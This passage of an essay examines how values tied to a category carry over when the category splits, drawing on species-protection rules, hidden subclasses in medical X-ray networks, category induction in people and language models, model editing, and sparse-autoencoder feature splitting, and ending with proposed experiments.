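| Value by genetic distinctness | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

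The union rule gives each new species full value. This halves the okapi's funding, although nobody has learned anything new about okapis. Equal shares avoid this by dividing the old species' value among the new ones, so if it had split in two, each would get half. But then no split could justify spending more on giraffes, even if it showed that they were far more varied than anyone had thought.

Dividing the giraffe money by headcount gives about $89 per animal. This treats individual giraffes alike, which is hard to object to if the fund's aim is their welfare. But it is an odd way to prevent extinctions, because the rarest species, the northern giraffe, gets the least money. If each species got an equal share instead, the fund would spend about $338 on each northern giraffe and $44 on each Masai giraffe.

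One common measure of distinctness is how long each lineage has evolved separately. Suppose, for simplicity, that the okapi and giraffe lineages parted 12 million years ago and that the three giraffes parted from one another 1 million years ago. When the giraffe counted as one species, the fund would have credited it and the okapi with 12 million years each. With three species, the giraffes have 11 million years in common and 1 million each of their own. That makes 14 million to the okapi's 12 million, so the giraffes get 14/26 of the money. The fund divides the credit for the shared 11 million years equally among the three.

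In general, if a lineage of age *T* proves to contain *n* species that parted from one another a time *t* ago, its value is

(*T* − *t*) + *nt* = *T* + (*n* − 1)*t*.

If the species split very recently, *t* is close to zero and the total stays close to *T*, as it would under equal division of the old value. If they split when the lineage began, *t* equals *T* and the total is *nT*, as it would be under the union rule. Most real splits fall between the two, and how far apart the daughter species are determines which rule is closer.

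By the same formula, if northern giraffes died out and the others survived, 1 million years of separate history would be lost. If all three died out, the loss would be 14 million years. Most of the value depends on some giraffes surviving, so a fund that uses this formula should worry most about threats that could wipe out all three.

This depends on what people valued. Someone who loves giraffes for their looks may find all three equally appealing and think the genetic discovery adds nothing. Kenyans may care most about the giraffes that live almost only in Kenya. The age of a lineage is a rough measure of its distinctness, and taxonomists disagree about the dates. A sensible fund would also not spend strictly in proportion to value, since a dollar may achieve ten times as much in one country as in another.

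Another drawback of giving each species full value is that it rewards splitting. A charity could raise the giraffes' share from $6 million to $9 million by persuading the fund to accept a new classification. Under CITES, by contrast, the same rule removes an exporter's incentive to seek a split, because every daughter species stays on the list. Whether the union rule invites manipulation therefore depends on what people hope to gain from a new name, and a government that uses one species list for both permits and grants may need two rules.

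### Keeping the old protection until someone looks

The salamander procedure, in which both daughter species keep the old protection until officials have reviewed each one, seems better than either extreme. A new classification is no evidence that the animals have become safer, and each daughter species has a smaller population than the old species had. Dropping protection by mistake could lead to an extinction, while keeping it by mistake mostly imposes permits and land-use restrictions that the government can lift later. The review matters too, because daughter species often face different levels of danger, as the two salamanders and some of the giraffes did.

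How well a default like this works depends on the reviewers. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) says that the Service has protected only three species in nearly two years, all under court order, compared with a historical average of 34 a year. Nearly 70 others are waiting for overdue final rules. The Center is a party to the lawsuit and chose its figures to help win it, but a backlog of that size would leave many provisional decisions in place for years.

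Such a delay is tolerable for a species that is already on the list. The frosted salamander kept its threatened listing while the 2019 recommendation awaited action. Giraffes had no American listing, so keeping their existing status would have left them unprotected. If the old status expired after a fixed time, a government could end protection just by failing to carry out the review. It is safer to keep the old status until the review is finished, even if a few thriving animals stay on the list longer than they need to.

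## Neural networks trained on coarse categories

When taxonomists divide a listed species, officials can look up the old entry and write two new ones. Developers can't do this with a neural network, because its categories and values aren't stored in a list. A network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as an X-ray or a sentence, into an output. During training, a program compares the outputs with examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. If the examples give two kinds of thing the same label, the network may treat them alike, nearly alike or quite differently.

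*Semantic Memory Redux*, by Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, describes Timothy Rogers and James McClelland's 2004 model of human concepts, which works this way. The model has no unit that stands for canaries or birds. Each object produces a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern activates the object's properties to varying degrees. Robins activate the typical properties of birds more strongly than penguins do.

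This means a network can partly follow the union rule. Suppose a tiny network has to learn to rate how good a mushroom is, and it calculates each rating by adding up one weight for each feature it detects. Both species of pepper-cap have a peppery smell, but one has a brown cap and the other has a grey cap. The weights start at zero, and the correct rating for either species is 1. After each error, the program changes the weights of all the features present by the same amount.

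- If the network trains only on brown caps, the weights for smell and brown each end at 1/2. A grey cap then scores 1/2, from its smell alone.
- If it trains on both species, the weight for smell ends at 2/3 and the weight for each colour at 1/3, so both species score 1. A third species with the same smell and a white cap would score 2/3.

The first network is like the cook who had met one species, and the second is like the cook who had unknowingly used both. The fraction of the value that the unfamiliar species gets depends on how many features the two species share and which of those the network detects. Nobody chose to make it half. A large network learns its own features, so researchers have to measure the fraction because they can't work it out in advance.

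### Hidden subclasses in X-rays

Medical labels are a good source of mixed experience because one diagnosis often covers several conditions that look different. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied what happens when nobody has recorded those subclasses. Its main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed a trained network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then sorted the test images by whether they showed a drain.

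The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For collapsed lungs as a whole, the AUC was 0.87, which matched the published figure. The table also includes a second collection of images, limb X-rays that radiologists had labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", for which the overall AUC was 0.91.

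| Label | Subclass | Share of labelled cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Collapsed lung | Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |
| Abnormal limb | Metal hardware | 11% | 0.98 |
| Abnormal limb | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 0.76 |

Most of the network's success with collapsed lungs came from patients whom doctors had already treated. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90 percent of the time if the image showed a drain, which indicates treatment, and 60 percent of the time otherwise. The network was therefore less reliable for untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill, than for treated ones, which are usually harmless.

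The network may have learned to detect the drain, which is easy to see. The figures don't prove this, because treated cases were also more common and had better labels. A stronger test would be to erase the drains from the images and see how far the scores fell. If the network did rely on drains, its training resembled the case of the cook who threw in mushrooms by the handful, in that both subclasses were present but a feature of only one produced most of the result.

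The limb X-ray results rule out the explanation that networks neglect whatever is rare. Metal hardware was the rarer of the two subclasses, yet the network found it almost perfectly because screws and plates are conspicuous. The network did worst on degenerative disease, the most common subclass. Its signs are subtle, and the original labellers had marked only 60 percent of those cases abnormal. They had applied the label unevenly, much as jewellers never valued balas rubies quite like other rubies.

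A very good average can also hide a weak subclass. In a third collection, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network caught 98.1 percent of hip fractures but only 90 percent of the subtle ones. It missed about 12 of the 643 fractures, including about 4 of the 38 subtle ones.

### Finding the subclasses in time

Developers who know the subclasses can account for them in training. Ordinary training minimizes the average error. Suppose one network errs on 5 percent of treated lungs and 40 percent of untreated ones, and another errs on 15 percent of both. With four treated patients for every untreated one, the first network has the lower average error, 12 percent, so ordinary training would select it. A method called GroupDRO, which minimizes the error on the worst group, would select the second. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes GroupDRO as the standard approach when developers know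 the groups, and lists newer methods that need fewer group labels, for instance by giving more weight to the examples a first network got wrong.

The hard part is noticing the groups, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to do it. An expert can list the subclasses beforehand, but will miss any nobody has thought of. An expert can also look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare subclass. Finally, a program can sort the images into clusters according to the network's internal activity. On the chest X-rays, this produced one cluster with few errors, where 84 percent of the collapsed lungs had drains, and one with many errors, where 17 percent did. On the limb X-rays, it failed to separate the subclasses.

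Training plausibly causes that failure, because it pushes a network to ignore differences that don't help it predict the label, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out. The better the network has learned to ignore a difference, the harder that difference is to recover from its internal activity. Sorting images by hospital records can also miss subclasses, since the records may omit whatever makes some images harder to classify, such as a slight change in how a machine took them. Both 2026 papers treat hidden subclasses as a continuing problem in medical imaging, seven years after the chest-drain result.

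### How people pass a property down

People don't treat all members of a category alike either. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman asked people how readily they would extend a new property from a category to its members. They extended it from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that penguins are birds, according to the summary in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024). Sloman concluded that people may be judging similarity rather than consulting a stored classification.

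His subjects may simply have forgotten about penguins, and Rajagopalan and Krishnan (2020) tested something close to this in *Emergence of Hierarchical Versus Similarity Relations in Known Categories*. They gave 49 people a fact such as "all wood is fibrous" and asked how probable it was that all pine is fibrous. Stating that all pines are wood made people more confident, but they still gave higher probabilities for typical members than for atypical ones.

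The effect appears even with familiar properties. Jönsson and Hampton, in *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy*, asked students whether all sofas have backrests and, elsewhere in the same booklet, whether all uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests. Anyone who accepts the first statement should accept the second. Across 28 such pairs, the students accepted the general statement 210 times, and in 56 of those cases (27 percent) they rejected the specific one.

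That is a mistake in logic because the sentences say "all", and without that word it need not be one. Jönsson and Hampton note that "sofas have backrests" means something closer to "sofas typically have backrests", which allows for exceptions. Most statements of value allow for them too. Someone who says that jade is precious has not committed herself to treasuring every kind of jade, so she can value an unusual kind less without committing a fallacy. Sloman's result gives reason to expect that in practice people will extend a value most readily to the subclass that most resembles what they already had in mind. Court buyers did roughly this when they chose Burmese jade that was nearly white.

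Murphy and colleagues taught people invented categories nested inside one another and timed their answers to questions about them. In three of four experiments, the times did not fit the idea that people were moving up a mental hierarchy. They fit only when people had memorized the hierarchy directly, as pairs of category names. The researchers conclude that people can reason this way but avoid it when possible.

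### Passing a property down in language models

A language model learns by predicting the next word or part of a word in a very large amount of text. It therefore picks up what people write about birds, robins and penguins without anyone giving it a classification. Early tests of how models used this knowledge had mixed results.

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested 22 models with pairs of sentences about made-up animals. For example, one sentence might say that a wug is a robin and therefore can fly, and the other would say the same of a wug that is a penguin. A model was right if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after the robin. The models averaged 68.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The average dropped to 59.2 percent when a sentence about a second made-up animal came before the statement about what a wug is, and to 47.2 percent when it came between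 that statement and the conclusion. Some of the larger models did far worse than chance when it came in between, apparently because they attached the property to the most recently mentioned animal.

Some of the successes were also accidental. When a model wrongly rated penguins as more likely to fly than robins, it still gave the right answer about the wug 41 percent of the time. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do now. The second sentence is still a good control, because without it a model could succeed just by associating "robin" with "fly".

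Rodriguez and colleagues adapted Sloman's question for four newer models with between 2 and 9 billion weights. They asked, for instance, whether robins are daxable given that birds are, using a nonsense property so that the models couldn't already know the answer. On about 4,000 pairs, the models answered correctly 79 to 90 percent of the time, saying yes for members of the category and no for outsiders. They were also more inclined to say yes when people judged the two things to be more alike, with a correlation between 0.59 and 0.68.

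Something outside a category can resemble its average member more than some actual members do. By the measure Rodriguez and colleagues took from human judgments, a bee resembles the average bird (0.92) more than a penguin does (0.82). A system that relied only on resemblance would extend a property of birds to bees before penguins. The models instead usually extended a category's properties to dissimilar members but not to similar nonmembers.

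Inside the models, however, category membership and similarity were hard to separate. The researchers located the part of a model's activity that seemed to carry the answer to "is this a kind of that?" They replaced it with activity from a different question and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. This worked 80 to 85 percent of the time on a balanced set of pairs, but only 63 to 67 percent of the time on a set made up entirely of dissimilar members and similar outsiders. When similarity was measured by how people use words, the success rate dropped only three to five points. So these models had no clean internal switch for category membership that a developer could use to apply the union rule.

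### A category made from scratch

Real animals make poor test material because nobody knows exactly what a model's training data contains about them. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing eight things with names like "bisder" and "ruper". They arranged them in a tree, with four pairs at the bottom and two groups of two pairs above them. Things that were closer together in the tree shared more properties. The training data didn't include the tree itself, only sentences giving each thing's properties, mixed in small amounts into ordinary text.

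The models also learned one extra property for a single member of a pair, such as that a bisder "chubbles bragely". The researchers then measured how probable the model thought it that a ruper, the other member of the pair, does the same. For comparison, they measured how probable it thought it that a ruper has some property it had read about only for a more distant thing. They called the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities the induction advantage:

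advantage = log *p*(property of its partner) − average log *p*(properties of distant things).

With natural logarithms, an advantage of 1 means that the model considers the partner's property about 2.7 times as likely as a distant thing's.

This is a case of late arrival, since the models had encountered the property only in bisders and had to either extend it to rupers or not. They extended it partly, giving the property the highest probability for the bisder, a lower one for the ruper and a lower one still for distant things. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the ruper lost its advantage over distant things. The models had therefore been extending the property because of what bisders and rupers had in common, and no shared name for the pair was involved.

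The advantage grew with the amount of ordinary text a model had been trained on beforehand, but shrank with model size when the amount of new text was held constant. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorize each fact separately and so have less need to group things. The larger models did memorize the facts faster and generalize from them more slowly, which supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others. The largest model tested had 7 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. If the pattern holds for values, a more capable model could be less likely to extend a lesson about one subclass to the next.

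### Moving a member to another category

When Romé de l'Isle separated spinel from ruby, buyers had to decide whether to value it differently. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) tested whether a language model's other beliefs about a thing change when someone edits the model to put that thing in a new category. If an edit makes the model believe that a cobra is a kind of dog, the model should also conclude that cobras bark. The benchmark has 976 such edits, covering animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments.

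They tried three ways of making the change in Llama 2, a model from 2023: ordinary further training, a method called ROME that alters a selected part of the weights, and putting "imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog" into the prompt. Further training and the prompt changed the stated category almost every time, and ROME did so 78 percent of the time. But of the properties that should have changed as a result, only 23 percent did after further training, 43 percent after ROME and 47 percent with the prompt. People given the same instruction to imagine the change got 86 percent right.

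The comparison with humans is fairest for prompting, the only method that gave the model the same instruction as the people. It would be odd to expect a person to reorganize everything she knew about cobras after a surgeon altered a few of her neurons. Even so, the result is a warning to developers that a model may correctly say a thing belongs to a new category but continue to treat it as it did before.

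*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) later found that edits to a broad category spread down to its members more strongly than edits to the members spread up. Specific items were also generally the easiest to edit. In biology, with the largest training set, edits succeeded 40.5 percent of the time for the most specific items and 20.3 percent for the broadest category. To stop a model from valuing one subclass, it might therefore work better to correct that subclass directly than to redefine the whole concept.

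Sobotka and colleagues also trained a model on one tree of invented things and then on a second tree that paired the same names differently. The model gradually forgot the old grouping, but it learned the new one less well than a model that had never seen the old one. Examples in the prompt worked much better. When training had taught a model to group one thing with another, a few repetitions of sentences in the prompt that grouped it with a third were enough to make the model extend its properties to the third instead.

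That makes the prompt a convenient but unreliable place to tell an agent that one of its categories has split. A misleading document in the same prompt could regroup the categories again, and the correction is lost once the prompt is gone.

### Splits in the tools that look inside

Researchers can also look for a category inside the network instead of testing behaviour. Sparse autoencoders are among the main tools for this. At any moment, the activity of part of a network is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary of patterns and describes that activity as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each unit in the dictionary responds to one feature, meaning one thing a person can recognize, such as punctuation or female names.

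The autoencoder's training balances two aims:

loss = (error in reconstructing the activity) + λ × (a penalty for using many units).

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) stresses that only the first term depends directly on the network under study. Researchers add the second term, the penalty, to make the result readable.

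When researchers enlarge the dictionary, they often see feature splitting, in which several narrower units replace a broad one. A unit for punctuation, for example, may become separate units for commas, full stops and question marks. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the old unit as approximately the union of several new ones that hardly overlap. This has the same form as C = A ∪ B, so a split in the dictionary can easily look like the discovery that a concept is disjunctive.

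The pieces often don't add up to the original because of a second effect, called feature absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to female names. If another unit comes to respond only to "Lily", the first may stop responding to that name. Someone relying on the first unit's label would think it still covered all female names.

The penalty on active units encourages absorption. Suppose a text contains ten female names, one of which is Lily. A faithful dictionary uses the "female name" unit ten times and the "Lily" unit once, for eleven activations in all. If the "Lily" unit instead represents "female and Lily", the "female name" unit can stay off for Lily, and the dictionary reconstructs the network's activity just as well with ten activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a general proof by Chanin and colleagues that absorption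 lowers the penalty without loss of accuracy whenever one feature occurs only together with a broader one. It also reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rose with dictionary size and with the pressure to use few units.

Suppose the company whose agent must not delete documents wants to know whether the agent's concept of a document includes automatic copies. An engineer finds a "document" unit that doesn't activate for automatic copies. The agent may not treat the copies as documents, or it may treat all documents alike and the unit may be inactive only because the dictionary has a separate unit for copies. A better test would be to change the activity that the "document" unit represents and see whether the agent treats the copies differently.

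The absorption rates also need careful interpretation, because researchers measure them against a direction they trained to detect the category. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this direction may not match the network's own units. A dictionary could therefore differ from the researchers' list of features and still describe the network correctly.

Several groups have proposed remedies. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to work alone, to help preserve the broad units. *Attribution-Guided Distillation* builds on these by using a measure of how much each unit contributes to the network's behaviour. *Tree SAE* arranges the units in a hierarchy of parents and children. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for spreading one feature across several units. If a punctuation feature has strength 1 in each of two sentences, a single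 unit that covers both has a combined size of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. Two units that cover one sentence each have sizes that add up to 2, so the penalty favours the single unit.

The last remedy would be the wrong tool for finding disjunctive concepts. If a network did treat commas and question marks as unrelated, a penalty that favours a single unit might hide this. A hierarchy seems better suited because it can keep a unit for the whole concept as well as one for each subclass.

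Researchers can check an internal split more convincingly when they know the right answer. Sobotka and colleagues ran a clustering program on the models' internal activity for their eight invented things. The program could not recover the tree they had designed before training, but after training it recovered the tree perfectly from one model and nearly perfectly from another. This is good evidence that the models had learned the categories, but it doesn't show how the models would value anything in those categories.

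### How to test a value directly

These experiments all concern labels and facts. Preferences and refusals depend on the same weights as facts, so they may spread in a similar way, but they may not, because developers usually train preferences later and by other methods, such as rewarding answers that people like. A direct test would combine the invented categories of *Latent Taxonomies* with a measure of value.

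The researchers could invent an object, the tovin, and train models to protect tovins, so that a model will give up ten coins to save a tovin but won't give up eleven. Tovins would come in two kinds with slightly different properties, but the training text wouldn't name the kinds. Half the models would train on both kinds (mixed experience) and half on only one (late arrival). The researchers would then teach some models in each group that tovins are really two kinds, without saying what either kind is worth. The other models would get an equally long lesson about something else.

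Finally, the researchers would measure how many coins each model gives up for each kind. A model that follows the union rule would give up ten for each, and one that divides the value equally would give up five for each. If resemblance governs the result, as it partly did for Sloman's subjects, late-arrival models might give up ten for the familiar kind and six for the other even before the lesson. The models that had the unrelated lesson are therefore needed to show what a model would have given up without learning of the split.

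A second version could tell the models why tovins are valuable, for example because they purify water, and later mention that only one kind does. A model that had learned to value clean water should then stop paying for the other kind, but one that had learned only to value tovins might go on paying ten coins for both. The researchers would need to repeat everything with different invented words and with the two kinds swapped, since a model may happen to prefer one name. They should also compare teaching the lesson in the training text with giving it in the prompt, because Sobotka and colleagues found that the two can have different effects.

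To test an agent already in use, the company could run several instances of its document agent on a disposable set of files, giving only some instances notes that distinguish people's own files from automatic copies, and count what each instance deletes. If the disk had plenty of room, an agent might keep every file even if it valued the automatic copies much less. The company would therefore have to fill the disk until the agent had to delete something, and then see what it deleted first.
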